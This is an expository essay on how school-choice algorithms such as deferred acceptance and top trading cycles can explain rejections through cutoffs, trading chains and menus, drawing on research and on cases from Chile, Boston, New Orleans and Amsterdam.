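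If Ella misses a large school's cutoff by two hundred places, I think she would very probably have got in with a priority two hundred and fifty places higher. It is less safe to say that she would have got in with a priority one place above the last child admitted, for the same reason as in Ana's market. The theorem is about schools that each admit many people, so it may not cover a very small school, even in a large city.

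A large market doesn't help when the change affects many applicants at once. Li and Mourifié, who studied a change in the weight Chilean universities give to exams and grades, had to calculate new cutoffs because the old ones would no longer have balanced demand and seats. In a market of any size, explaining why the cutoff was where it was still requires describing demand and seats, though that explanation is no longer about Ben.

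### Just missing a cutoff

Economists rely on the large-market argument to estimate how a place at a particular university affects a student. Applicants just above a cutoff are much like those just below it, so any later difference between them is probably due to the place. The difficulty is working out where an applicant just above the cutoff would have gone if she had fallen just below it.

Bertanha, Luflade and Mourifié (2023), in *Causal Effects in Matching Mechanisms with Strategically Reported Preferences*, do this for Chilean university programmes, which admit by score. They take the cutoffs as given and define a student's budget set as the programmes whose cutoffs she meets, plus the option of not enrolling. To find what would have happened if she had just missed programme *j*, they remove *j* from the set, along with any programme with the same score and cutoff, and look for her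 favourite among the rest.

Suppose four programmes use the same score, and programme 4 has the highest cutoff and programme 1 the lowest. Two students score just above the cutoff for programme 4, so all four are open to them. The first ranks them 3, 4, 2, 1. She goes to programme 3, and would have gone there with a slightly lower score too, so the cutoff at programme 4 did not affect her result. The second ranks them 4, 1, 2, 3. She goes to programme 4, but a slightly lower score would have sent her to programme 1. I think a near-miss letter should likewise give the cutoff and the place that depended on it.

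In 2010, 88,000 Chilean applicants could each list up to eight of 1,092 programmes. Bertanha and colleagues compared admission to medicine at the Pontifical Catholic University in Santiago with admission to each of the five most common next-best programmes. In all five cases, admission to the medical programme made students more likely to graduate from it, but by different amounts. The increase seemed smaller for students whose next-best option was science at the same university than for those whose next-best option was medicine at the University of Chile.

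Like Li and Mourifié's, these estimates are ranges because the submitted lists don't fully show what students wanted. Students know their scores when they apply, and they can look up earlier cutoffs. For 70 per cent of medical programmes, the cutoffs of the previous three years accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in the current cutoff. Applications to a programme peak among students whose scores are close to its cutoff, and a 2014 survey found that many students who would have liked to study medicine left it off their lists when their scores were too low. For 302 pairs of programmes, the researchers compared their ranges with estimates that take the lists at face value. Between 12 and 25 per cent of those estimates fell outside the ranges, depending on the outcome and the assumptions.

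If a student leaves medicine off her list because last year's cutoff discouraged her, she will still receive an accurate explanation of her result, based on this year's cutoffs and the list she submitted. The explanation won't mention medicine, because she didn't apply for it.

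## How can a rejection be explained when someone with lower priority got the seat?

A district can answer "others had higher priority" only if its rule never admits an applicant over someone with higher priority who wanted the seat. Top trading cycles (TTC) doesn't guarantee this. Suppose Ana's district had used TTC with the same lists, priorities and seats.

### Ben and Cem trade

In each round of TTC, every school that still has a seat points to the remaining applicant with the highest priority there, and every remaining applicant points to her favourite among those schools. The pointers always form at least one circle. Every applicant in a circle gets the school she points to and leaves, and the others go on to the next round.

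In round 1, River points to Cem, Hill to Ben and Park to Ana. Ana and Ben both point to River, and Cem points to Hill. Ben, River, Cem and Hill form a circle, so Ben gets River and Cem gets Hill. Only Ana and Park are left for round 2, so Ana gets Park.

Both boys now have their first choice, and Ana is where she was under deferred acceptance (DA). DA had to rule out this allocation, even though it is efficient, meaning nobody could get a better place without someone else getting a worse one. TTC is always efficient and strategy-proof, but no rule can guarantee both efficiency and stability.

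Under DA, the boy who got the River seat ranked above Ana there. Now the boy who gets the seat ranks third at River and Ana ranks second, so her parents will want to know why he was admitted and she wasn't.

### A cutoff for each pair of schools

The district could describe the trade. *The Cutoff Structure of Top Trading Cycles in School Choice* (Leshno and Lo, 2018) shows that cutoffs can still summarise the result, but top trading cycles (TTC) needs one for each pair of schools. For schools *b* and *c*, the cutoff is the lowest priority at *b* that anyone traded for a seat at *c*. The two can be the same school, since an applicant may take the seat she has priority for. An applicant can reach *c* if her priority at any school *b* meets that school's cutoff for *c*, and TTC assigns her to her favourite of the schools she can reach.

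| Priority used | To get River | To get Hill | To get Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| At River | nobody | 1st | nobody |
| At Hill | 1st | nobody | nobody |
| At Park | nobody | nobody | 1st |

Ana has second priority at River, third at Hill and first at Park, so she can get a seat only at Park. The district could write: "The seat at River went to the child with first priority at Hill. You are third there." This is true, and Ana can work out her result from the full table and her own priorities, without seeing anyone's list.

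It is also easy to misread. Ana's parents might wrongly conclude that priority at River was worthless, because nobody used it to get in there. If Ana had ranked above Cem at River, she would have got the seat in round 1. As under DA, a change in one child's priority can change the cutoffs.

The table also leaves out what Ana could trade, her place at the top of Park's priority list. If either boy had ranked Park first, she would have been part of a circle and got River. The letter would be better if it added that neither boy did.

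Leshno and Lo give an example with two schools of 120 seats each and 300 students, two thirds of whom prefer school 1. A student with top priority at one school and bottom priority at the other gets her first choice, whichever school that is. A student in the middle of both orders can't get into school 1, because priorities at the two schools aren't added together. So a student with the lowest priority at school 1 can get in while students with middling priority at both schools are rejected.

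The table grows quickly with the number of schools. The city with 500 schools and 70,000 applicants has 250,000 pairs of schools, so its table would be 500 times as long as the DA notice and almost seven times as long as a list of where everyone is going.

Gonczarowski and Thomas prove that no other kind of notice can avoid this growth in general. If there are more applicants than the square of the number of schools, a notice that lets every applicant learn her own result needs about one bit for each pair of schools in the worst case. With fewer applicants, it needs about one bit per applicant, ignoring logarithmic factors. A town with 20 schools could still publish its 400 cutoffs. A letter to one family about one school needs only one column of the table, although that column has 500 entries in the larger city.

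It is also harder under TTC to say what would have happened if other children had applied differently or withdrawn. With *n* applicants and *n* schools, describing how one applicant's list affects the schools open to another takes only about *n* bits under DA, but Gonczarowski and Thomas show that it can take about *n*² under TTC. In this market, Ana would have got River without Ben. But under TTC, unlike DA, further withdrawals can undo such a gain in some markets, because one of the children who withdrew might have been the applicant's trading partner.

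### If Ana took the seat

The district could instead show Ana that insisting on her priority would get her nowhere. Troyan, Delacrétaz and Kloosterman (2020), in *Essentially Stable Matchings*, define a test for this. The district grants her claim and lets everyone who loses a seat make the same kind of claim:

1. Ana takes River, and Ben loses his seat because he has the lowest priority there.
2. Ben claims his favourite among the schools that have an empty seat or a pupil with lower priority than his. That is Hill, where he displaces Cem.
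3. Cem does the same. He claims River, where he has first priority, and displaces Ana.

The chain stops when the first claimant loses the seat or when someone takes an empty one. If the first claimant loses the seat, Troyan and colleagues call her claim vacuous. They call an allocation essentially stable if every claim against it is vacuous. Ana's claim is vacuous and is the only one here, so TTC's allocation is essentially stable. Acting on her claim would have left both boys with their second choices. Troyan and colleagues also prove that a chain starting from an essentially stable allocation never helps anyone and leaves everyone it moves worse off.

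In a letter, this might read: "If we had given you River because you rank above Ben, we would have had to give it to Cem, who ranks above you." Troyan and colleagues expect that untrained people could follow such a chain if someone explained it step by step. Ana would still have to take the district's word that Ben prefers Hill to Park and Cem prefers River to Park.

This argument works only when the claim is vacuous, and TTC doesn't guarantee that. Suppose Cem had listed Hill, Park, River. Ben and Cem would have made the same trade, and the table of cutoffs would be identical. But if Ana then claimed River, Ben would move to Hill, Cem would take the seat Ana left at Park, and nobody would take River from her. DA would have given her River with these lists, so she missed the seat because the allocation used TTC. Troyan and colleagues give a five-student example in which TTC also leaves someone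 with a valid claim.

TTC assigns Ana to Park whether or not her claim is vacuous, so the claim's vacuity can't be why she was assigned there. The chain is a good defence of the result, but it doesn't describe how TTC reached it. A district using the chain would have to check each child's claim separately, and would need a different explanation for children whose claims hold up.

One solution is a rule under which they always fail. Kesten's rule, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA), does this if every student agrees to waive her priorities. In a simplified version, the program runs DA, finds the schools that no student placed elsewhere prefers to her own, makes the placements at those schools final, and runs DA again for everyone else. Here Park is such a school. Once Ana's place there is final, Ben and Cem no longer compete with her, and each gets his first choice.

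Troyan and colleagues show that DA is the only strategy-proof rule whose allocations are always essentially stable. Because DA is not always efficient, an efficient rule whose allocations are always essentially stable cannot be strategy-proof.

### Who could have gained

Ortega and Arribillaga (2026), in *Justifiable Priority Violations*, ask what a child loses when the district overrides her priority. They start from DA's allocation and consider only changes that leave everyone at least as well off. They argue that a child has no grounds for complaint if she gained from the change or if no such change could have helped her. She has grounds if the district overrode her priority to make a change that didn't help her, when another such change would have.

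To see who could have gained, we can draw an arrow from each applicant to everyone whose DA place she would prefer to her own. An applicant can gain only if she is on a circle of arrows, where each person can take the next person's place. Under DA, Ana is at Park, Ben at Hill and Cem at River. Ana and Ben both point to Cem, and Cem points to Ben. Ben and Cem form a circle, but nobody points to Ana, because both boys prefer their own places to Park. She can't gain, so on this view letting Ben take River is justifiable.

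Ortega and Arribillaga turn the idea into a rule called Just-Below-Cutoffs. For each school, the rule picks the highest-priority applicant who missed the DA cutoff, wants the school and could gain, if there is one. At River it skips Ana and picks Ben, and at Hill it picks Cem. Each school then points to the school where its chosen applicant is now. If the schools form a circle, each chosen applicant in it moves to the school that picked them. River and Hill point to each other, so Ben and Cem swap.

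The rule always finds an improvement if DA's result is inefficient, but it may not find every improvement. In one example with six students, only one improvement is justifiable. After that change, two of the students would still want to swap places, but the swap would override the priority of another student who could have gained from a different change.

"You could not have gained anyway" is a true claim about what could have happened to Ana, but she can't check it without the other lists. There is also a moral difficulty, because the children whose priorities the district may override without giving them anything include those with the worst results. *Identifying and Quantifying (Un)Improvable Students* (Ortega, Ziegler and colleagues, 2024) shows that a student whom DA leaves without any place can never gain from changes of this kind. Ortega and Arribillaga would reply that these children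 lose nothing, because they end up in the same position whichever improvement the district chooses.

In Kesten's own approach, each student can agree before the program runs to waive her priorities where doing so wouldn't worsen her own assignment, and the rule respects the priorities of everyone who refuses. If Ana consents, the boys swap, and if she doesn't, DA's result stands. She goes to Park either way. If her parents later ask why Ben is at River, the district can show them the form they signed. The form is easy to check, but it explains only why the district was allowed to pass her over. The rest of the explanation still depends on the boys' lists.

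Not everyone agrees to waive their priority. Ortega and Arribillaga cite a laboratory experiment in which 52 per cent of participants consented. They also prove that no consent-based rule that leaves everyone at least as well off as DA can meet three reasonable demands at once. Such a rule should never make a student worse off for consenting, never produce a result that could be improved under the existing waivers, and always produce an efficient allocation when the waivers permit one.

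How much the choice of rule matters depends on the market. Ortega and Arribillaga compared these rules on the lists of 64,893 Chilean applicants for 2026. They assumed the lists were honest, even though none of the alternatives to DA is strategy-proof. In the table, their extended version of Just-Below-Cutoffs also allows a priority to be overridden if its holder gains from the change. The figures combine entry to primary and secondary school.

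| Rule | Applicants better off than under DA | Priority violations | Justifiable violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EADA, everyone consents | 3,617 (5.6%) | 11,859 | 63% |
| EADA, 52% consent | 191 (0.3%) | 137 | 65% |
| Extended Just-Below-Cutoffs | 761 (1.2%) | 1,589 | 100% |

The theory suggests far larger numbers. Ortega, Ziegler and colleagues prove that in random markets with one seat per school, the share of students who could gain approaches 100 per cent as the market grows. Real families probably start much closer to their first choice. In the Chilean data, DA gave primary school applicants their 1.55th choice on average, which leaves less to improve.

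Ortega, Ziegler and colleagues say about 2 per cent of students in New York could have gained, while Troyan and colleagues put the number at over 4,000 a year, which would be about 5 per cent of 80,000 applicants. Both cite the same 2009 study. Even the larger figure is modest, but it would mean that thousands of children got a worse place than necessary.

Flanders has scheduled the introduction of EADA, according to *What Pareto-Efficiency Adjustments Cannot Fix* (Ortega, Ziegler and colleagues, 2026). This may provide the first evidence from practice.

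### Boston, New Orleans and Amsterdam

A task force of civic leaders reviewed Boston's school choice system from 2003 to 2005 and recommended TTC because it left families more choice. The school district chose DA instead, writing in 2005 that TTC's "behind the scenes mechanized trading" made the process less transparent.

The same report raised another objection besides the lack of transparency, and a clearer letter to Ana would not answer it. The objection, quoted in *Efficiency, Justified Envy, and Incentives in Priority-Based Matching* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and colleagues, 2020), is that trading draws attention to the priority and away from the district's reasons for granting it. Suppose Cem has first priority at River because his sister goes there. The district wanted to keep siblings together, but under TTC he uses the priority to get into Hill, and the River seat goes to Ben, who has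 no connection with the school.

New Orleans did adopt TTC, in 2012, and is the only place known to have used it for school admissions. *Minimizing Justified Envy in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, reports that officials wanted as many children as possible to get their first choice. They knew TTC would be hard to explain, so they trained their staff in how it worked and published an overview for families before the first round.

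After one year they switched to DA for three reasons. They hoped to bring in more schools, including some that select pupils by audition and might try to bypass the assignments. Parents found TTC hard to understand, and staff had trouble explaining why one child had a seat and another didn't. The state's education department also thought justified envy might be open to legal challenge under a law that had expanded vouchers for private schools.

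The researchers reran both rules on the district's data with 100 different lottery draws. Of 1,196 applicants, an average of 772 got their first choice under TTC and 762 under DA. TTC left 158 applicants with justified envy, and DA left none. So TTC gave about ten more children their first choice, but it left 158 children whom the district could not tell that everyone admitted ahead of them had higher priority. Given these numbers, switching to DA seems reasonable even if staff could have explained TTC well.

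Priorities did matter under TTC in New Orleans. A serial dictatorship, which ignores priorities, would have left 213 applicants with justified envy, compared with those 158 children, and there would have been about six times as many cases of one applicant justifiably envying another. However, Che and Tercieux (2018), in *Top Trading Cycles in Prioritized Matching*, show that in a standard model with random preferences and priorities, the effect of priorities under TTC disappears as the market grows, so TTC creates almost as much justified envy as a random serial dictatorship.

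Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also prove that when each school has one seat, no efficient and strategy-proof rule can remove some of TTC's justified envy without creating new cases of it in this or some other market. A district could cite this result to Ana's parents to defend TTC, but it doesn't explain why their daughter in particular lost a seat to a student with lower priority.

In Amsterdam, the dispute arose under DA. In 2015 the city's secondary schools held separate lotteries, and some pupils preferred each other's places. Parents sued for the right to swap and lost. After DA, Ben and Cem would likewise each hold the seat the other wants. If a district let them swap, it would have to explain to Ana why Ben got in with a worse lottery number. Families who expected swaps would also have a reason to list a popular school just to have something to trade.

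Some economists think better explanations might have helped TTC. In *Top trading cycles*, Morrill and Roth (2024) write that economists advising school districts should help design the communication as well as the rule (quoted by Gonczarowski and colleagues). They add that a newer proof by Gonczarowski and colleagues might have helped them explain more clearly why TTC is strategy-proof.

The proof relies on TTC giving the same result whatever order the program removes the circles in. The program can therefore leave Ana until no circle is possible without her. Ben and Cem trade first, leaving only Park. Nothing on Ana's list could have affected their trade, and she gets her favourite of what is left.

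That would reassure parents who worry that they filled in the form wrongly. But staff in New Orleans had to explain why one child got a seat and another didn't, which the proof doesn't do. Pairwise cutoffs come closer to explaining this, but Leshno and Lo worked them out only after New Orleans had given up on TTC. With these cutoffs, staff could at least have told a family which priority had got the other child in.

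## Could a different ranking have brought a better result?

Ana's parents may worry that they should have put Park first or left River out. The reruns already showed that every complete list she could have submitted sends her to Park. Economists use the idea of a menu to work out whether a different list could have helped a given applicant.

### What each child could have had

An applicant's menu is the set of results she could obtain by some report while everyone else's reports, the priorities and the seats stay the same. In symbols,

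*M*ᵢ(*P*₋ᵢ) = { *f*ᵢ(*P*′ᵢ, *P*₋ᵢ) : *P*′ᵢ is any list that *i* could submit }

Her menu *M*ᵢ(*P*₋ᵢ) doesn't depend on her own list *P*ᵢ, so nothing she writes on the form can change it. Under deferred acceptance (DA), ignoring the option of no place, Ana's menu is {Park}. Ben's menu is {Hill, Park}, because he gets Hill from any complete list that ranks Hill above Park and gets Park from any other complete list. Cem's menu is {River, Park}.

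In 1979 the economist Peter Hammond proved that a rule is strategy-proof exactly when every applicant always gets her favourite school from her menu. Gonczarowski and colleagues present a short version of the proof.

Ana's menu contains every school she could have got by submitting some list, including her true one. If the rule is strategy-proof, no other list would have got her a school she prefers to the one her true list gets her. So by submitting her true list, she gets her favourite school on the menu.

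Suppose instead that everyone always gets her favourite from her menu. A false list doesn't change Ana's menu, so it can only get her something already on it. Her true list gets her the best option on that menu, so the rule is strategy-proof.

A district that uses DA or top trading cycles (TTC) can therefore tell every family, "No other list would have got you a school you prefer." The district knows this is true without rerunning the allocation.

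This is true only if "prefer" means "ranked higher on your form". Suppose Ben's parents had thought Hill was out of reach and submitted River, Park, Hill. He would have gone to Park. No list could have got him into River, the only school above Park on that form, but his true list would have got him into Hill. Mistakes like this happen. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) ran an experiment with parents and found that DA does not induce truth-telling, although it was the only rule they tested under which manipulation never brought a better result.

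The sentence also explains very little, since it is equally true for a child who got her first choice and one who got her ninth. Telling each family its menu explains more. Ana's letter could read, "Given what the other families submitted, Park was the only school you could have got." Ben's could read, "You could have had Hill or Park, and you ranked Hill higher."

### Finding the menu

The district could find Ana's menu by running DA once for each school, each time with a list that contains only that school. In a city with 500 schools that means 500 runs for one child. Gonczarowski and colleagues discovered that a single run is enough:

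1. Take the applicant out of the market and run DA with the schools making the offers.
2. Her menu is every school that ranks her above someone it ends up with, plus every school that still has an empty seat.
3. She gets the school on the menu that she ranked highest.

These are the three runs for the small market:

| Applicant removed | River ends with | Hill ends with | Park ends with | Menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
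| Ana | Cem | Ben | nobody | Park |
| Ben | Ana | Cem | nobody | Hill, Park |
| Cem | Ana | Ben | nobody | River, Park |

In the run without Ben, for example, River and Hill both make their first offer to Cem, and Park makes its first offer to Ana. Cem keeps Hill's offer, so River makes an offer to Ana, who gives up Park for it. Park then makes an offer to Cem, who declines, and Park is left empty. Ben could therefore have had Hill, where he ranks above Cem, or Park, but not River, where Ana ranks above him.

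In the run without Ana, it matters that the schools make the offers. If the applicants applied instead, the run would end with Ben at River and Cem at Hill. Ana ranks above Ben at River, so River would seem open to her, but her application would start the chain of rejections that ends with Cem in River's seat. When the schools make the offers, River makes its first offer to Cem, and he keeps the seat because Ben has the seat at Hill.

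The proof that this works in every market relies on two known facts. The first is that DA is strategy-proof, so a school is on Ana's menu exactly when she would get it by listing it alone. The second is that the same applicants get places in every stable allocation, so she would also get the school with that list if the schools made the offers. In that version, she gets the school exactly when it makes her an offer. Each school makes offers in priority order, so it makes her one only if it ranks her above whoever it would end up with without her.

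The description also shows that a higher priority can't hurt a student under DA. If Ana moved up in the order at some school, the run without her would stay the same, so her menu could grow but never shrink.

Menus can be surprisingly short. Suppose there are 1,000 schools with one seat each and 1,001 applicants, and all the lists and priority orders are random. To find one applicant's menu, we can let her decline every offer instead of removing her, and count the offers she receives. The run ends once each of the other 1,000 applicants has had an offer. That takes roughly 1,000 × log 1,000, or about 7,000 offers, and about seven of them go to her. Her favourite of these seven random schools will be at roughly place *n*/log *n* on her list, which is 145 for *n* = 1,000. With one applicant fewer, applicants would on average get about their seventh choice. A letter could name this applicant's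 whole menu in a line or two, but she might find it hard to believe that so few schools were open to her.

Families who compared letters might notice that Park, with its one seat, is on all three menus. Each menu is correct for one child if the other two lists stay the same, so it doesn't follow that all three children could have gone to Park together. Gonczarowski and Thomas prove directly from the menu description that no seat goes to two applicants, but they cannot imagine how anyone could convey the proof to laypeople. Researchers have separately tested whether people understand the description itself.

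### One description for everything?

Serial dictatorship can be described in a way that shows both how the seats are shared out and why an honest list is best. When Ana's turn comes, the places still free are her menu, and the description then continues with the next person.

To find Ana's menu, TTC needs only a small change, also used in the proof that it is strategy-proof. The program leaves Ana until last, and the schools that remain at that point are her menu. It can then complete her circle and any others. With the lists in this market, Ana's menu is again {Park}, while Ben and Cem could each have had any of the three schools.

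Ana can go last under DA too. But at that point Ben's place at River and Cem's at Hill are only provisional, and we can't tell that Cem will return for the River seat without knowing what the boys listed next.

Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that no small change to the usual description of DA avoids this. They consider descriptions that read each applicant's list from the top down, work out one applicant's menu before looking at her list, and then find the whole allocation. The usual description of DA only has to track who provisionally holds which seat, which takes about *n* bits for *n* applicants and *n* schools, ignoring logarithmic factors. A description that also produces the menu needs about *n*² bits, nearly as much as storing every list. In the worst case, finding Ana's menu requires reading the other applicants' lists almost to the end, and the effect of her choice on those applicants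 can depend on everything in their lists.

A computer can easily store that much. The theorem matters for people following an explanation on paper or in a video, who can keep track of little more than one tentative allocation. The theorem doesn't apply to the menu description, which drops two of the requirements by going through the schools' priority orders from the top down and finding only one applicant's place. A district that uses DA may therefore need to give families two descriptions, one of how it fills the schools and one of why they can safely rank schools honestly.

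### Why a cutoff can't answer the question

Cutoffs show which schools an applicant had high enough priority for, given the list she actually submitted. A different list could have changed the cutoffs, so they may not show whether it would have brought her a better result.

Ben meets the cutoff only at Hill. At Park he ranks second, and Ana, who ranks first, has the seat. Park is still on his menu, because Ana is there only because of rejections that his list helped cause. If he had put Park first, she would have kept River and he would have got Park.

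The opposite can also happen. Suppose Ana's parents play safe and put Park first. Ana goes to Park, Ben to River and Cem to Hill. Ana's menu is still {Park}, so putting River first would have left her at Park and denied both boys their first choice. But the cutoff at River is now third place, and Ana is second. Her parents see that a boy with lower priority got in and wrongly conclude that she would have got into River if they had been less cautious.

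Gonczarowski and Thomas repeat an example with four students in which both gaps occur at one school. One student who ranks above the person admitted couldn't have got in with any list, while another who ranks below that person could have. No simple correction based on priority will turn the set of students who rank above the person admitted into the set who could have got in.

If a single lottery number is the only priority, the schools whose cutoff an applicant meets are the same as those on her menu, because both are the schools with a seat left when her turn comes. The two should also nearly match at large schools, where one applicant's list hardly moves a cutoff. The difference matters most for small schools with separate priority orders.

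Menus are much harder to publish than cutoffs. Gonczarowski and Thomas show that a notice listing everyone's menu needs about *n*² bits in the worst case, under both DA and TTC, even if the priorities are already public. With many applicants per school, the bound grows with the square of the number of schools. A private letter avoids the problem, since one child's menu is only a yes or no for each school.

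Under DA, an additional applicant can only remove schools from another applicant's menu. Without Ben, Ana's menu would be {River, Park}. Adding Ben removes River if he ranks Hill above Park, and otherwise removes nothing. Gonczarowski and Thomas found that these removals follow a regular pattern in every market, which is why one applicant's effect on another's menu is much shorter to describe under DA than under TTC.

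### When a better list did exist

Under immediate acceptance, the answer to Ben would be different. River takes Ana in the first round and Hill takes Cem, and both decisions are final. Ben has the highest priority at Hill, but the seat is gone by the time he applies, so he ends up at Park. If he had ranked Hill first, he would have got the seat.

His menu is {Hill, Park}, as it is under DA, but this time he doesn't get his favourite from it. By Hammond's theorem, that alone shows that the rule is not strategy-proof. A faithful letter would have to say something like, "Hill filled up in the first round. With your priority, you would have had the seat if you had listed Hill first." This counterfactual is true, but it is also advice to rank schools tactically next time, and in this case the tactic would have sent Cem to Park.

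A district can't avoid this through careful wording. If it writes only that Hill was full, Ben's parents will probably infer, wrongly, that he had no chance there. Families who already know how the rule works don't need the letter, so leaving out the tactical part mainly disadvantages the others. Van der Klaauw and co-authors compared immediate acceptance with DA and found that students from disadvantaged backgrounds benefit most from a switch to DA.

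Tactical ranking can also worsen the average result. According to *Asymptotic Equilibrium Analysis of the Boston Mechanism* (2025), immediate acceptance does well on average when all students rank schools honestly. With 1,000 students and 1,000 schools, the average student gets about her seventh choice. But the paper also finds an equilibrium, in which no student can gain by changing only her own list, where the average student's school has a rank on the order of *n*/log *n* on her list. Here *n* is the number of students and also the number of schools, and *n*/log *n* is about 145 when *n* is 1,000.

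Limiting the length of the list creates the same difficulty under DA. Suppose Ana's true order is River, Hill, Park, and the form has room for two schools. She honestly lists River and Hill. Cem takes River from her, Ben keeps Hill, and she has nowhere left to apply. Park's seat stays empty, although she has the highest priority there. The faithful explanation is that she would have got Park if she had listed it as one of her two schools.

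The limit doesn't remove any school from her menu, because she can get any school on it by listing that school alone. With the limit, DA gives her her favourite of the menu schools she *listed*. The district can still truthfully tell her that no other list would have got her a school she ranked above her result. To answer the question her parents are really asking, it would also have to name the schools on her menu that she left out, which is again advice on what to list. If the family had lines to spare, the limit wasn't what kept those schools off her list.

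### Amsterdam since the guarantee

Amsterdam has tried several of these arrangements. According to *Verslag Loting Matching 2024* (2024), until 2015 pupils applied to one secondary school, and if they lost its lottery they chose from the schools that still had room. This system resembles immediate acceptance. In 2016, after disputes over swaps in the 2015 central lottery, the city began giving each pupil a single lottery number, which amounts to serial dictatorship in random order.

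Even then the rule was not entirely strategy-proof, because a pupil with priority at a school could use that priority only by ranking the school first. *Eerste analyse matching en loting vo Amsterdam 2016* (2016) therefore treats lists as true preferences only for pupils who made no use of priority.

Many pupils were unhappy with places far down their lists, so the school boards introduced a placement guarantee. Tasnim, Verhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Strategic Risk in School Choice*, date this change to 2019 and write that it made the system manipulable. But the boards' association, OSVO, had already announced the guarantee in *Centrale Loting & Matching voor plaatsing van basisschoolleerlingen in het voortgezet onderwijs* (2018). It applied to pupils who listed at least four, six or twelve schools, depending on their school track. In 2018, 87 per cent of the 7,420 pupils got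 their first choice. Six got no offer, and all six had lists too short for the guarantee.

The incentive probably comes from how pupils with bad lottery numbers are placed. If such a pupil honestly lists a less popular school, she will go there. If she fills all twelve lines with popular schools instead, they may all be full when her turn comes, and the boards then have to find her a place anyway. OSVO's *Matchingsprotocol* (2019) assured families that listing a popular school would not reduce their chances at the others on the list, but it did not mention that doing so might improve those chances.

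Two other details from 2018 make it harder to say what a different list would have done. The boards changed the waiting lists so that pupils who had ranked a school first came ahead of all others, whatever their lottery numbers. A family could therefore miss a seat that became free later because they had put the school second. The boards also did a trial run after the lists were in and moved places between tracks at nine schools, which gave 49 more pupils their first choice. Hammond's argument assumes that a pupil's own list can't change her menu. That isn't strictly true if the boards adjust the seats after seeing the lists, although one list among 7,420 would rarely matter.

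The boards didn't publicise the new opportunity widely, and knowledge of it spread informally. To discourage gaming, they then stopped publishing the anonymised lists and each school's cutoff, the lowest lottery number that had got a pupil in. Pupils therefore lost the figure that best explained their own rejection. The cutoff was useful for tactics only because of the guarantee. Under plain serial dictatorship, no family could have used it to gain from a false list. OSVO's *Procesomschrijving Centrale Loting en Matching* for the 2025–26 school year still included the guarantee.

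Tasnim and colleagues wanted to know whether openness would make gaming worse, or whether seeing the risks would put parents off. In 2025 they surveyed 140 parents whose children were about to enter the lottery. They asked each parent to imagine preferring school A to B and B to C, and told them that a false list might help. The parents then chose between three lists: the honest A, B, C; a mild strategy, A, B, X; and an aggressive one, A, X, Y. X and Y were oversubscribed schools that the imaginary family didn't really want.

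Listing an unwanted school could help under the rule used in the survey. The survey's odds came from historical Amsterdam data and a rank-minimising rule, which makes the average position of pupils' assigned schools on their lists as good as possible. *Strategic manipulation of preferences in the rank minimization mechanism* (2024) shows that such rules can place pupils much better than a random serial dictatorship but are sensitive to false lists.

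Ana's market without priorities shows why. With honest lists, the rule gives Ben and Cem their first choices and Ana her second, for a total of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If Ana moves Hill above Park, Park becomes her third choice and the total for the same assignment rises to 5. Giving Ana River, Cem Hill and Ben Park also totals 5, so the two assignments tie. If the program breaks the tie at random, Ana has an even chance of River and otherwise still gets Park.

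The parents chose three times. First they saw no odds, then realistic odds under which the strategies carried substantial risk and offered little benefit. For the third choice, the researchers raised the aggressive list's chance of getting school A to 90 per cent.

| What parents saw | Honest list | Mild strategy | Aggressive strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No odds | 80.1% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Realistic odds, high risk | 57.4% | 38.3% | 4.3% |
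| Favourable odds, low risk | 40.4% | 20.6% | 39.0% |

The honest list was the most common choice in every scenario, though only narrowly in the last. Tasnim and colleagues conclude that clear information about risks may reduce harmful strategies, and recommend showing families the odds. The University of Amsterdam Informatics Institute's *How can algorithms allocate school places fairly* (2026) goes further, reporting that explaining the risks can discourage strategic ranking.

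The results give little support for the claim that accurate odds deter parents from submitting strategic lists. When parents saw the realistic odds, the share of honest lists fell by almost 23 percentage points, while the number of parents using the aggressive strategy fell only from eight to six. Tasnim and colleagues also base the claim on simulations in which strategic lists helped just 1 to 2 per cent of Amsterdam's pupils. Yet more than a third of the parents chose the mild strategy, even though the odds they saw were meant to be realistic and unattractive.

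The scenarios came in a fixed order, so some parents may have changed their answer only because they were asked again. More than half of the parents held at least a master's degree, and no real school place depended on the answers. The researchers suggest that parents of children applying to the most competitive tracks were more cautious, but none of the personal characteristics they tested had a statistically significant effect.

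## Does advice on what to change still work when many people follow it?

No other list would have got Ana into River, but a higher priority there would have. If River ranked applicants by exam score, her parents would naturally ask for recourse, in this case what score she should aim for if she applies again.

Under deferred acceptance (DA), trying for a higher score is at least safe because, as the menus showed, a higher priority can't hurt an applicant. Economists say such a rule "respects improvements". In *A tale of two mechanisms*, Balinski and Sönmez (1999) show that the applicant-proposing version of DA is the only stable rule with this property. They were studying university placement in Turkey, where the rule in use could penalise students for better test scores.

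The same thing can happen under DA if the schools make the offers. Suppose Fay prefers North, Gus prefers South, each school has one seat, and Gus has first priority at both. Both schools make Gus an offer, he takes South, and North then makes an offer to Fay, who gets her first choice. But if Fay does better in South's entrance exam and overtakes Gus there, South makes its first offer to her and North makes its first offer to Gus. Each student accepts their only offer, so Fay ends up at South instead of North because she did better in the exam.

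When applicants propose, "a higher score would have got you in" can be sound advice for one person. The district only has to rerun the rule to check that the score it names is high enough.

### Sixty people with the same advice

Suppose a school has 100 seats and admits by exam score. This year the cutoff is 80, and the school admits 70 applicants who scored above 81 and 30 who scored between 80 and 81. It tells 60 rejected applicants to reach 80, and all of them reach 81. Suppose also that everyone applies again the next year and nobody else's score changes.

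The 70 highest scorers still get in. That leaves 30 seats for the 60 applicants with 81, so half of them miss out. The 30 people who got in last time with scores below 81 all lose their places.

Yet each of the sixty would have got in if she alone had scored 81. The advice would have worked for 30 of them at once, since there were 30 people they could overtake. If *n* applicants reach 81 and *n* is more than 30, each has a 30/*n* chance of getting in. If all sixty had scored exactly 80, as the school told them to, almost none would have got in, because nearly all of the 30 would still have been ahead of them.

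Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated this kind of competition over 50 rounds. They started with 100 artificial applicants, whose scores came from a simple model with two random features. In each round the ten highest scorers got a place and left, and the others received advice on how to reach the latest cutoff. Eight to twelve newcomers then joined, depending on the simulation. The researchers defined reliability as the share who got a place among applicants who had acted on the advice and reached the previous cutoff. In the 100-seat example that would be 30 out of 60, or 50 per cent.

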